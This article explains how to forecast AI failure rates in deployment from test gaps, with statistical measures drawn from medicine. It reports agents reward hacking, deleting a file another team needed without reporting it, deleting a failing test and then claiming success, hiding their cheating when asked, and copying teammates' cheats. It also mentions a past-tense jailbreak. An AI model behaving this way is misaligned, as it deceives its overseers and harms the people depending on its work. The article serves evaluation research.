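# Using gaps measured in clean AI tests to forecast failures in deployment

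## The forecast from test to deployment and why it is needed

Testers evaluate an AI system by running it on chosen tasks and counting how often it fails. Developers, buyers and governments use these counts to compare systems, but their decisions depend on how the systems will behave in ordinary use, on tasks that nobody chose in advance and whose right answers may be unknown. When they base those decisions on the counts, they are forecasting that behavior.

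A current example is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave on safety tests, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. One of the tests concerns cheating by agents, which are models that take a series of actions with tools instead of just giving one reply. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

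Cheating here means reward hacking, which is satisfying the check on a task without achieving the task's purpose. Gray Swan also counts it as cheating when an agent crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one case, an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a shared store of ready-made software parts. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Each model's score is the mean of its cheating rates in 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios span 11 environments, and the testers repeated every variant five times. Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data. It pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

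Suppose a software company is choosing between the two models for work on its own codebase. The tracker is partly for such buyers, according to a Ukrainian news report on the launch, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Cawley (2026) draws the inference from test to workplace in the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. In Taiwan, 何 (2026) reported advice that companies should look for a rate near zero, because agents handle thousands of checks a day and small rates add up (*OpenAI與Anthropic新模型評測出爐 複雜任務作弊率大降至5%以下*). If each check counts as one run, a company with 2,000 checks a day would see 16 cheats a day at a rate of 0.8% and 82 at 4.1%. These figures are right only if the percentages from the 25 scenarios also hold in the company's codebase.

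### What the terms mean

A clean test is a controlled evaluation with fixed inputs and a known way to mark each output. Deployment is use of the system by real users or inside an organisation, on inputs the tester did not choose. The biggest difference is that testers can build in ground truth, a trustworthy record of whether each output was right or wrong. For example, they may know that another team still needs a cached file, so the grader (the person, program or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure) can check the output against that fact. In a working codebase, often nobody knows the file is needed until the other team complains.

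The failure rate is the share of runs in which a defined failure occurs, so it depends on both which runs are counted and what counts as a failure. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that cheating accounted for 37.1% of passes on a cybersecurity benchmark. It also cites two earlier audits, one that found cheating in 0.3% of logs and another that found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Differences in models and auditing explain some of the spread. But a share of all logs and a share of successful runs are also different quantities, and comparing them requires converting one to the other.

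The failure ratio is one failure rate divided by another, which is called the baseline rate. With GPT-6.2 Astra as the baseline, Claude Fable 5.2 has a failure ratio of 4.1 / 0.8, or about 5.1. This ratio is uncertain because the failure rates are themselves estimates. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, and Faisal gives its confidence interval as 1.2% to 7.8%. If the same interval applies to Claude Fable 5.2, its ratio could be anything from 1.5 to almost 10, before allowing for any error in the 0.8.

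### Gaps between models, conditions and users

A gap is any difference in failure rates, and how a company can use it depends on what is being compared. Comparing Astra with Fable 5.2 measures a gap between models. Both models faced the same scenarios, and the company could also give them the same work.

Other gaps appear when the same model works under two conditions. Kouremetis ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three different prompts, and the overall cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the prompt forbade cheating in the harshest terms. For four of the models, though, a prompt against cheating increased it. A company that uses one of those four and relies on the average would wrongly expect such a prompt to reduce cheating.

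Some conditions are harder to control than a prompt. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that share a record of their work. Of the agents that had earlier seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. So the same model could fail at quite different rates in a company that runs one agent at a time and in a company that lets hundreds read each other's submissions. A test of agents working alone is a poor guide to the failure rate in the second company.

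Gaps between groups of users are harder to interpret, because the groups ask different questions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday US culture and 12% of questions about Ethiopian culture, which gives failure rates of 21% and 88%. An Ethiopian who asks the model about daily life in Ethiopia would face the 88% failure rate, but one who asks it to fix a spreadsheet might not. The forecast for a group therefore needs information about what its members ask.

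### Forecasts of rank, ratio and rate

A rank forecast predicts which system will fail more, a ratio forecast predicts by what factor, and a rate forecast predicts how often a system will fail. For the software company, a rank forecast might be that Fable 5.2 will cheat more than Astra, a ratio forecast that it will cheat about five times as often, and a rate forecast that it will cheat in 4.1% of runs. Correct rates for both models would give the ratio, and a correct ratio would give the rank, but the rank alone would not give the ratio, and the ratio alone would not give the rates.

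The rank, the ratio and the rate serve different decisions. If the models cost the same and do the work equally well, the rank is enough to choose between them. The ratio gives the share of failures that a switch would remove. At a ratio of 5.1, moving from Fable 5.2 to Astra would remove about 80% of the cheating, however much there was. The rate is needed to decide whether to deploy either model at all, or how many reviewers to hire.

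A ratio on its own cannot supply that rate. The arithmetic is

rate of Fable 5.2 in deployment = failure ratio × rate of Astra in deployment,

and the test provides only the ratio. The last term has to come from somewhere else. Three invented values show how much depends on it:

| Astra's rate in deployment (assumed) | Fable 5.2's rate if the ratio of 5.1 holds | Extra cheating runs per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
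| 0.01% | 0.051% | about 4 |
| 0.8% | 4.1% | about 330 |
| 10% | 51% | about 4,100 |

At an assumed 20% the forecast for Fable 5.2 would pass 100%, so the ratio cannot hold at every baseline.

Published comparisons often leave the baseline out of their headlines. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, the AI security nonprofit FAR.AI (2026) announced a ranking of how well models' safeguards hold up. A hundredfold gap could mean 50% against 0.5%, or one in ten thousand against one in a million. Readers can work out the baseline when a report gives both the absolute and the relative change. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks that offered natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Simple changes to the environment cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7% of its earlier level, so the baseline was about 6.5% and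 about 0.8% remained.

That baseline still comes from a test. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the AI research group Transluce, comes closer to a deployment baseline. It examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then announced that it had converted the tests. Even this 2% does not fit into the equation above, because it measures a different failure and is a rate per session.

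The ratio between two rates can stay the same from test to deployment even when both rates change a lot. Suppose an agent can cheat only when a task leaves a shortcut open, and that all 25 test scenarios leave one open, but only one in ten tasks in the company's codebase does. If everything else stays the same, the two rates drop to 0.08% and 0.41%, and the ratio is still 5.1.

But if other conditions change, the ranking can be wrong too. Suppose that, across 25 scenarios, Astra cheats in one run out of five in a single scenario and never in the others, for an average of 0.8%. Suppose Fable 5.2 cheats in every run of a different scenario and never elsewhere, for an average of 4%. A company whose daily work resembled the scenario where Astra cheats would see Astra cheat in 20% of runs and Fable 5.2 in none. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so a buyer can check for such a pattern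 before relying on the average.

A model's rank on one kind of failure also does not extend to others. Google's Gemini 4 models had cheating rates between 8.0% and 19.5%, well above those of the best models. Yet Faisal reports that the newest Gemini models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads.

### Why the company cannot just measure deployment

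The company needs the forecast because it often can't count the failures in its own codebase. The most common obstacle is the lack of an answer key. A reward-hacking agent produces work that passes the company's automatic checks, so they record a success. Asking the agent doesn't help much. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. Users' impressions can also mislead. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which software developers believed AI was making them more productive while it slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex coding tasks.

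User complaints provide some record of failures in deployment, but they don't show how often agents fail. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, and a classifier labelled 217 of them, or 6.0%, as reward hacking. That figure is a share of complaints, and it can't be converted to a share of runs because nobody counted the runs that drew no complaint. The reports are also unverified, and the best-concealed cheats are the least likely to be included.

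Rare failures are hard to measure even when every output can be marked. If an agent does something disastrous once in 100,000 runs, a company that carefully reviews 1,000 runs has about a 1% chance of seeing it. The company will most likely record zero failures for both models and learn nothing about the gap between them.

Finally, the system may not be in use yet. A developer deciding whether to release a model has no deployment to measure. A buyer has little more to go on, because new models now arrive so quickly. Gray Swan lists five model reports dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. By the time a company has collected a few months of good records on one model, it is probably choosing among that model's successors.

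### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues conclude that a model's performance before deployment does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in the real world. They call the difference between test results and real-world behaviour the "evaluation gap" and give several reasons for it. Many benchmarks do not accurately measure the ability they are meant to measure. A multiple-choice format, for instance, lets a model reach right answers by shortcuts. Testers also cannot foresee every way a model can fail. For example, researchers got past models' safety training just by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

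Bengio and colleagues rely on two studies to support the claim that good scores can go together with bad behaviour. In one, researchers gave language models extra training to make them sound warm. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable models. This is strong evidence that a benchmark can show almost no gap where a large one exists, which would make even a rank forecast fail. But the experiment used specially trained models and gives no failure rate for any product. The other study found that models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers in a set of more than 300,000 medical interactions. This shows that a high score does not rule out harm, but Bengio and colleagues give no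 rate for those answers and do not say whether the higher-scoring models gave fewer of them, which a buyer would want to know.

Another study they cite is closer to the software company's problem. An AI agent wrote code that worked, but people still had to put significant effort into documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. If the test measures whether code works and the company measures whether it can merge the code, the failure rate will be higher at the company than in the test from the first day, even with the same model. All of this evidence dates from before December 2025 and concerns models older than Astra and Fable 5.2. Newer models may well fail less often, but the test would still measure something different from what the company needs.

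A forecast from test to deployment can fail in several ways. A gap may hold as a ratio but vanish as a difference in percentage points, or the reverse. Deployment may include kinds of cases that the test lacked. Accuracy may fall on new data even when the cases look familiar, and without an answer key the company has to estimate the fall indirectly. Harder tasks can bring out failures that easy ones do not. Thaman found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder variants. A model that refuses a request in conversation may carry it out once it has tools. The failure that matters most may be too rare to appear in any test. Attackers will change their methods to suit the defences they meet, and some models can recognise a test and behave differently in it. Comparing forecasts with what happened after release would show how much each of these problems matters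 in practice, but few people have done so.

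## Differences, ratios and odds: which measure of a gap carries over

Suppose model A fails 1% of the runs in a clean test and model B fails 4%. A company already uses A and has found, by checking a sample of its work by hand, that it fails 30% of the time in deployment. The company is considering switching to B, which is cheaper, and wants to forecast how often B would fail. It could assume that the gap between the models will stay the same, but the forecast depends on how it measures the gap. B's 4% is both 3 percentage points more than A's 1% and four times as much, and the difference and the ratio can't both stay the same when A's rate rises to 30%.

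There are at least five ways to hold the gap constant. In the formulas below, a and b are the failure rates of A and B in the test, and a′ is A's failure rate in deployment. Each formula gives the forecast for B's failure rate in deployment, and the last three columns show that forecast for three values of a′.

| What stays constant | Value in the test | Forecast for B | a′ = 0.1% | a′ = 1.5% | a′ = 30% |
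|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success ratio, (1 − b) / (1 − a) | 0.970 | 1 − 0.970 × (1 − a′) | 3.1% | 4.5% | 32% |
| Risk difference, b − a | 3 points | a′ + 3 points | 3.1% | 4.5% | 33% |
| Probit shift, Φ⁻¹(b) − Φ⁻¹(a) | 0.576 | Φ(Φ⁻¹(a′) + 0.576) | 0.60% | 5.5% | 52% |
| Odds ratio, [b / (1 − b)] / [a / (1 − a)] | 4.125 | 4.125a′ / (1 − a′ + 4.125a′) | 0.41% | 5.9% | 64% |
| Failure ratio, b / a | 4 | 4a′ | 0.40% | 6.0% | 120% |

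Medical researchers call the failure ratio the risk ratio or relative risk, and the success ratio the survival ratio. The odds are the number of failures per success. At a 30% failure rate, A has 3 failures for every 7 successes, so its odds are 0.43. Multiplying by the odds ratio from the test, 4.125, gives B 1.77 failures per success, or a failure rate of 64%. The probit scale uses the inverse of the normal distribution function, Φ, to convert a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. On this scale, the test rates are −2.33 for A and −1.75 for B, so B is 0.58 higher. Adding 0.58 to −0.52, the value for 30%, gives 0.05, or a failure rate of 52%.

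If B fails in 32% or 33% of runs, it would cause two or three extra failures per 100 runs, which a lower price might justify. If it fails in 64%, it would cause 34 extra failures. Neither end of the table always gives the more cautious forecast, because the order reverses when A fails less often in deployment than in the test. If A's rate in deployment is 0.1%, the forecast from the risk difference is almost eight times the forecast from the failure ratio. The formulas nearly agree only when A's rate in deployment is close to its rate in the test.

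Some of the formulas also give impossible answers. If A fails more than 25% of the time, a constant failure ratio of 4 would put B above 100%. If the company used B and found that it failed 2% of the time, a constant risk difference would put A at −1%. The odds ratio always gives a forecast between 0% and 100%, but *The choice of effect measure for binary outcomes* (2016) points out that a constant odds ratio implies no effect when the baseline rate is exactly 0% or 100%. A company that had seen no failures from A would have to forecast none from B.

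All five formulas rank B above A, so the choice among them affects ratio and rate forecasts but not rank forecasts.

### Why the baseline rate changed

The right formula depends on why A fails so much more often in deployment. The company can often find out by reading the failures.

Suppose the extra failures come from the company's build server, which crashes at random and ruins 29% of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded. A's success rate falls from 99% to 70%. The crashes would hit B just as often, so its success rate would fall from 96% to 68%, meaning it would fail 32% of the time. The ratio between the two success rates stays the same because the crashes shrink both by the same factor.

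Suppose instead that the company's tasks are harder. One way to model this is to assume that a model fails when a task's difficulty exceeds its skill, and that the company's tasks are harder than the test's by the same amount for both models. If difficulty follows a normal distribution, the probit shift stays constant and B fails 52% of the time. If it follows a logistic distribution, which has a similar shape but fatter tails, the odds ratio stays constant and B fails 64% of the time. The 12-point difference comes entirely from the shape of the tails. The company can learn little about that shape from a test that A almost always passes, so it has no good way to choose between the two forecasts.

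The failure ratio stays constant when the only change is how common the tasks are on which either model can fail, as in the earlier example of a codebase with few shortcuts. But this can't explain a rise in A's failure rate from 1% to 30%. Such tasks would have to become 30 times as common, so they could make up at most 3.3% of the test. B failed 4% of the test, so they must make up at least 4%.

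A constant risk difference requires B's extra failures to fall on runs where A would succeed, both in the test and in deployment. For example, 3% of tasks might be in a programming language that B handles badly and A handles perfectly. If the same 3% appear in the company's work, and A's new failures are all on other tasks, where B fails equally often, B will fail 33% of the time. This is possible, but it's a lot to assume without checking.

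### The dispute in medicine

Doctors have the same problem as the company when they apply a drug's effect, measured in one group of patients, to a patient whose risk is higher or lower. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure, in which the doctor estimates the patient's risk without the drug and then applies the published effect to it. The answer is right only if the effect, expressed in the chosen measure, is the same for the trial group and for patients like this one.

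*A Unified Framework for the Transportability of Population-Level Causal Measures* (Boughdiri, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for a range of measures and shows what each approach requires. To carry over the effect, researchers need data on untreated patients in the new population, just as the company needed to know A's failure rate in deployment. Without such data, they have to make the stronger assumption that patients of the same kind have the same average outcomes inside and outside the trial, both with and without the drug.

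Some effects have the same failure ratio across very different baselines. *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of blood pressure drugs that cut the five-year risk of stroke to 0.6 times its former level, both in patients who started at 1.5% and in patients who started at 20%. The risk fell by 0.6 percentage points in the low-risk group and by 8 points in the high-risk group. A doctor who applied the low-risk group's difference to the high-risk group would have underestimated the benefit by a factor of 13.

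Even so, Colnet and colleagues prove that carrying over the risk difference can require data on fewer patient characteristics than carrying over other measures. They separate characteristics that affect a patient's outcome with or without treatment from those that change the treatment's effect. In one simulation, six characteristics affected the outcome, and three of these also changed the effect. Four of the six, including two of those three, differed in frequency between the trial and the new population. Adjusting for those two was enough to carry over the risk difference, but carrying over the other measures required adjusting for all four.

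The outcome in that simulation was a quantity with no upper limit, and the treatment simply added to it. A failure either happens or doesn't, and Colnet and colleagues use Russian roulette to show why this matters. Suppose researchers make some people play once and then count deaths over 28 days. The game kills one player in six, but it can't add to the deaths among people who would have died in that time anyway. If b is the risk of dying without playing, the risk with playing is

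b + (1 − b) / 6.

The game adds nearly 17 percentage points to the risk of death for healthy people, but only 1.7 points for people with a 90% chance of dying anyway. The success ratio is 5/6 for both groups. The risk difference now depends on everything that affects b, so it loses its advantage and needs as much adjustment as the other measures.

Colnet and colleagues prove that for a treatment that never helps anyone, such as Russian roulette, the success ratio among patients of one kind depends only on the harm the treatment does, whatever their baseline risk. For a treatment that never hurts anyone, the failure ratio likewise depends only on the benefit. The biostatistician Mindel Sheps recommended this choice of ratios in 1958. According to *Mindel C. Sheps* (2022), researchers in fields including entomology, philosophy and computer science have since arrived at the idea independently.

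Huitfeldt and colleagues defend Sheps's rule by considering how a treatment works. Penicillin causes a severe allergic reaction in people with certain genes. If those genes are equally common in two countries, penicillin will cause a reaction in the same share of the people who would otherwise have had none, so the success ratio will be equal in both countries, even if other allergies are far more common in one of them. This requires two strong assumptions, that penicillin never prevents a reaction and that people with the genes are no more prone to other allergies than anyone else. Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues (2019), in *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects*, add that violating the first assumption matters little if few people respond in the opposite direction or if the baseline risks are similar.

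The choice of ratio can reverse a medical decision. Huitfeldt and colleagues cite an Israeli study in which a Covid-19 vaccine multiplied the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, by 3.2. If a patient's risk is already 1%, this failure ratio gives a risk of 3.2% after vaccination, which might be a reason to refuse the vaccine. The same result expressed as a success ratio is 0.999973, which gives the patient a risk of only 1.003%.

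Supporters of the odds ratio start from the problem that a risk ratio can forecast risks above 100%. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) repeats an argument by Doi and colleagues that a single odds ratio can hold across studies with very different baseline risks, but a single risk ratio can't. The limit at 100% does cause trouble. Bakbergenuly, Hoaglin and Kulinskaya (2019), in *Pitfalls of using the risk ratio in meta‐analysis*, examined the standard statistical model in which the risk ratio varies from study to study. In one of their examples, the typical ratio is 1 and the baseline risk is 30%, yet the model puts the treated group's risk above 100% in about 11% of studies. Capping or discarding those values biases the average.

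Xiao, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"*, reply that the argument for the odds ratio is circular. Doi and colleagues assumed a model in which the odds ratio is constant, then showed that it carries over in that model. Data are needed to tell whether it stays constant among real patients. Xiao and colleagues checked whether each ratio rose or fell with baseline risk in 20,198 meta-analyses, which are studies that pool the results of several trials. The pattern varied across settings, and they conclude that neither ratio carries over everywhere. They recommend reporting how the effect changes with baseline risk.

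There is also a theoretical objection to the odds ratio. Two groups can have the same share of people who respond to a treatment and still have different odds ratios. Equal shares would make the odds ratios equal only if they made every other measure equal too. Huitfeldt and colleagues, who prove this, warn against drawing sweeping conclusions from it, but it means that knowing how a treatment works gives no special reason to choose the odds ratio.

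Another problem with the odds ratio is that it can change when groups are combined, even if it is the same in each group. In an invented example from Colnet and colleagues, treatment multiplies the odds of an outcome by 6 among both women and men, but by only 3.9 in the combined population. (Their table gives the reciprocals, 0.17 and 0.26.) Among the women, 20% have the outcome without treatment and 60% with it. Applying the combined ratio of 3.9 to the women would forecast 49% with treatment. Likewise, when test scores average over easy and hard tasks, the odds ratio between two models' averages can be wrong for the company's tasks even if the odds ratio on each kind of task carries over perfectly.

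Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022) made the largest comparison of the measures, in *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes of the risk difference, relative risk*. They reanalysed 64,929 meta-analyses from the Cochrane Library, a collection of reviews of medical evidence, using the risk difference, the risk ratio and the odds ratio. For each measure they calculated I², the share of the variation between trials that sampling error does not explain. I² was zero in 48% of the meta-analyses with the risk difference and in about 56% with either ratio. The risk difference had the higher I² in about 40% of the meta-analyses and the lower I² in 10% to 15%. The pattern was similar in the 3,125 meta-analyses that remained when they kept just one from each review.

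This is fairly good evidence that risk differences vary more than ratios in medicine, but it does not help choose between the two ratios. Bakbergenuly and colleagues note that the two ratios are nearly equal when risks are below about 10%. Zhao and colleagues are also cautious about their own result, because I² is unreliable with few trials or rare events, and it grows with the size of the trials even when the true variation stays the same.

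Their finding is compatible with the theorem of Colnet and colleagues, which describes how much a forecaster needs to know when the risk difference does not depend on the baseline. The Cochrane data suggest that in practice it often does. A constant difference is therefore hard to justify as a default for a company that knows only the two test results and A's rate in deployment. However, the data come from medical treatments and may not apply to AI models at all.

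### Gaps between models and gaps between conditions

A company does not add B to A the way a doctor adds penicillin to a patient's treatment. The two models differ in their training data, their size and much else, and the test does not show which of these differences produced the gap. The gap is descriptive in the sense that it records how two finished products performed on the same tasks. A buyer can use it to compare them, but it gives no information about how B's extra failures come about, which Sheps's rule requires.

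Huitfeldt and colleagues similarly see no reason to expect the effect of sex to stay constant on any scale. Their argument for expecting a constant effect depends on a natural default, such as not taking penicillin, and neither sex is a default for the other. Neither A nor B is a default either. B may fail on some tasks where A succeeds and succeed on others where A fails, and then neither ratio has a simple meaning.

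A gap is causal when a tester takes one model, changes one condition at random and keeps everything else the same. Apart from chance, only that condition can have produced the gap, and the tester can ask how it works. Kouremetis's harshest prompt against cheating is one such condition. If the prompt can only prevent cheating, the measure to carry over under Sheps's rule is the failure ratio, the cheating rate with the prompt divided by the rate without it, which is 8.5% / 33.0%, or 0.26. A company whose agents cheat in 10% of runs would then expect the prompt to cut this to 2.6%. Carrying over the difference instead would give an impossible rate of −14.5%. But the assumption that the prompt can only prevent cheating fails for the four models that cheated more when told not to.

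Knowing the cause of a gap does not always determine which scale to use. In Vaid's experiment, seeing a teammate's accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 32% to 70%. Suppose a company's agents cheat in 5% of runs when they work alone, and it wants to let them read each other's work. Because seeing a cheat is harmful, Sheps's rule is to use the success ratio, which compares the shares of runs without cheating. That ratio is 0.30 / 0.68, or 0.44, and it gives a forecast cheating rate of 58%. The failure ratio, which compares the cheating rates themselves, is 2.2 and gives a forecast of 11%.

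The better forecast depends on why the company's rate is only 5%. If nearly every task leaves room for cheating and the agents rarely try, a teammate's example could change what most of them do, and 58% is believable. If only a few tasks leave room for cheating, the example can't create more of them, and 11% is closer. More agents in Vaid's experiment would not have settled which case applies, but the company can check by counting how many of its own tasks have a shortcut.

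### Sampling error in a ratio

So far the example has ignored sampling error. Suppose A fails 2 of 250 runs and B fails 10 of 250. The failure ratio is 5. Bakbergenuly and colleagues give the usual formula for its uncertainty, which works on the logarithm of the ratio:

standard error = √(1/10 − 1/250 + 1/2 − 1/250) ≈ 0.77.

Dividing and multiplying 5 by e^(1.96 × 0.77), or about 4.5, gives a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1 to 23. If testers repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio.

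Most of the uncertainty comes from the better model. The term 1/2, for A's two failures, makes up more than four fifths of the total under the square root. One more failure by A would have lowered the ratio to 3.3, and one fewer would have raised it to 10. A leaderboard's largest ratios usually involve a model that hardly ever failed, so they are often the least certain. Ten times as many runs with the same failure rates would narrow the interval to between 3.1 and 8.1.

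The risk difference is 3.2 percentage points, and its interval, from 0.5 to 5.9, looks less alarming. Both intervals exclude equal performance, so the test supports a rank forecast, at least for tasks like those tested. A ratio forecast of "about five times" has much weaker support.

The uncertainty in the ratio matters more when the ratio is used to forecast a failure rate. Suppose A also fails 0.8% of runs in deployment and the failure ratio carries over exactly. B could then fail anywhere from about 90 to about 1,800 times in 10,000 runs. Or suppose A fails 30% of runs in deployment and the odds ratio carries over exactly. The interval for the odds ratio is 1.1 to 24, so the forecast for B runs from 32% to 91%, which is too wide to be useful even though the odds ratio is the right scale in this case.

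Even these intervals are probably too narrow. Bakbergenuly and colleagues note that the usual formula is biased, and its normal approximation is poor when one model has only two failures. The formula also treats every run as independent, but testers often run the same scenario several times, and a model that cheats once in a scenario is likely to cheat in it again. If B's 10 failures all came from 10 runs of one scenario, they would be closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Testers can allow for this by resampling whole scenarios instead of single runs when they calculate the interval.

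### When a gap between user groups justifies action

Gaps between groups of users are especially hard to measure with small samples, because the group that a system serves worst often has the fewest cases in the test. A team that reacts to every gap will spend time and money correcting noise, but if it ignores uncertain gaps it may leave real harm in place.

*What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) proposes a rule for deciding whether to correct the system, collect more data, monitor or do nothing. The rule uses the size of the gap, the probability that the true gap is large enough to matter, the width of the confidence interval and the number of relevant cases from the smaller group. In the paper's simulations, a rule based only on the size of the gap raised a false alarm in 37% of the cases that needed no action and missed 16% of the real problems. The proposed rule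 cut these figures to 3.7% and 4.8%, and its average loss, counting both kinds of error, was 19% lower.

They also tested whether a rule tuned in one setting would work in five others, all simulated, which they call deployment regimes. In four, the cost of the rule's decisions was within 2% of that of a reference rule suited to the setting. In the fifth, where real disparities were very rare, the cost was 54.5% above the reference. Tuning had made the rule worse there, since the untuned version was 27.8% above the reference. Evidence about rare disparities builds up slowly, and the tuned rule waited too long for it.

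Fan and Wang then applied the rule to 38 audits on standard fairness benchmarks. Using a simple threshold on the size of the gap, a team would have corrected the system in 32 of them. The rule recommended correction in 8 and collecting more data first in 20 others. Nobody knows which recommendations were right, because the benchmarks do not record whether a correction was needed. Fan and Wang checked only whether the recommendations stayed the same when they resampled the data. The study shows that the rule recommends immediate correction less often than a simple threshold does, but because it did not follow any system in use, it does not show that the rule leads to better decisions in deployment.

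This rule also depends on the choice of scale because it measures gaps in percentage points. If a system fails 10% of the time for one group and 20% for another in the test, and both rates are ten times lower in deployment, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 1. That could fall below the threshold for action, although the second group's requests still fail twice as often. For rare but serious disparities, Fan and Wang suggest pooling data from outside sources, deliberately sampling more cases from the affected group, or acting as a precaution before the usual evidence is available.

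## The assumptions needed when deployment inputs differ from test inputs

A model's failure rate in a test is an average over the kinds of task in it, so the rate changes when the mix of tasks changes, even if the model gets no worse at any of them. Suppose model C fails 1% of short requests and 10% of long ones. In a clean test with 90% short requests, it fails 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9% of the time. At a company where only 30% of requests are short, it fails 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 10% = 7.3% of the time.

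The same sum works for any number of kinds. A system's failure rate in deployment is always

the sum over kinds of case of (share in deployment × failure rate in deployment within that kind).

The company can get each kind of run's share in deployment from its logs, but it doesn't know the failure rates in deployment, so it uses the rates from the test. Statisticians call this reweighting, because it is equivalent to weighting each test run by its kind's share in deployment divided by that kind's share in the test. Here each short run counts as a third of a run (30/90) and each long run counts as seven (70/10).

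The substitution is right only under certain assumptions:

- The failure rate within each kind is the same in the test and in deployment.
- Every kind of case in deployment also occurs in the test, a condition called overlap.
- The company has recorded every difference between the test and deployment that affects failures.

For example, if the company's long requests are mostly about an obscure programming language and nobody recorded the language, the 10% measured in the test will be wrong for those requests.

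Reweighting can change a rank forecast as well as a rate forecast. Suppose model D is worse than C on short requests but better on long ones:

| Model | Short requests | Long requests | Test (90% short) | Deployment (30% short) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1% | 10% | 1.9% | 7.3% |
| D | 2% | 5% | 2.3% | 4.1% |

C does better than D on the test but worse in deployment. A forecast that held the gap between their averages constant, on any scale, would have wrongly put C ahead in deployment.

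The forecast is also less precise than the test result. If the test had 1,000 runs, then only 100 were long, and C failed 10 of those. The forecast depends mostly on those 100 runs. Its 95% confidence interval is 3.2% to 11.4%, compared with 1.1% to 2.7% for the test rate. A common rule of thumb is to divide the number of runs by the average squared weight, which is 5 here, so the forecast is about as precise as one from 200 runs drawn from the company's own mix.

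### Kinds of case that the test lacked

Suppose 20% of the company's requests contain screenshots, which the test never included, while 24% are short and 56% are long. The short and long requests contribute 0.24 × 1% + 0.56 × 10% = 5.8 percentage points to C's failure rate. The screenshots could add 0 to 20 points, so the rate could be anywhere from 5.8% to 25.8%. More runs on short and long requests would not narrow this range. If the company assumes that C fails on screenshots at least as often as on long requests, the lower end rises to 7.8%.

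The rank forecast may still be usable. D's range of 3.3% to 23.3% overlaps with C's, but both models would face the same screenshots. D is 2.6 points ahead on everything else, so it stays ahead unless its failure rate on screenshots is at least 13 points higher than C's. The company may have good reason to rule that out even if it doesn't know how often either model fails on screenshots.

Some gaps in test coverage are easy to notice in a log, such as screenshots when the test had none, but others are not. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) describes an evaluation that assumed patients would give the model all the relevant facts in one clean prompt and then follow its instructions perfectly, but real users did neither. If every prompt in a test is complete, reweighting the results can't show how the model handles incomplete ones.

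The shares in deployment may also depend on the model. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) notes that what users type depends on the model's replies, the interface and the workflow, and that past conversations alone are not enough to predict how users will behave next. If D asks more clarifying questions than C, users will send it more short replies, and a mix taken from C's logs will be wrong for D. Replaying C's stored requests through D has the same problem.

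### Selection diagrams

The company may see from its logs that its requests are longer than the test's but not why, and the right forecast depends on the reason. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) illustrates the problem with a medical trial in Los Angeles whose result researchers want to apply in New York, where people are older. If the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities, the researchers can average the effects measured at each age in Los Angeles, weighting each by the share of New Yorkers who are that age.

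But suppose the trial recorded language skill, which rises with age, and nobody recorded age. The Los Angeles result applies unchanged if New Yorkers are no older and simply learn language skills earlier. If they are older, the result doesn't apply, and weighting it by skill won't correct it, because people with equal skill in the two cities will tend to differ in age.

Selection diagrams make these assumptions explicit. An arrow runs from each cause to its effect, and a square marked S points at anything that may work differently in the new setting. A small diagram for the company might be:

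length ← difficulty → failure

Hard tasks take longer to describe and are more likely to defeat the model, but length itself does no harm. The forecast then depends on where S points:

| S points at | Why the company differs from the test | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A plug-in pastes a whole file into every request | Use the test rate of 1.9% unchanged |
| Difficulty | Staff bring harder tasks | Record difficulty in both places and reweight by it |
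| Failure | The company's software breaks runs that would have succeeded in the test | Mark a sample of outputs from deployment |

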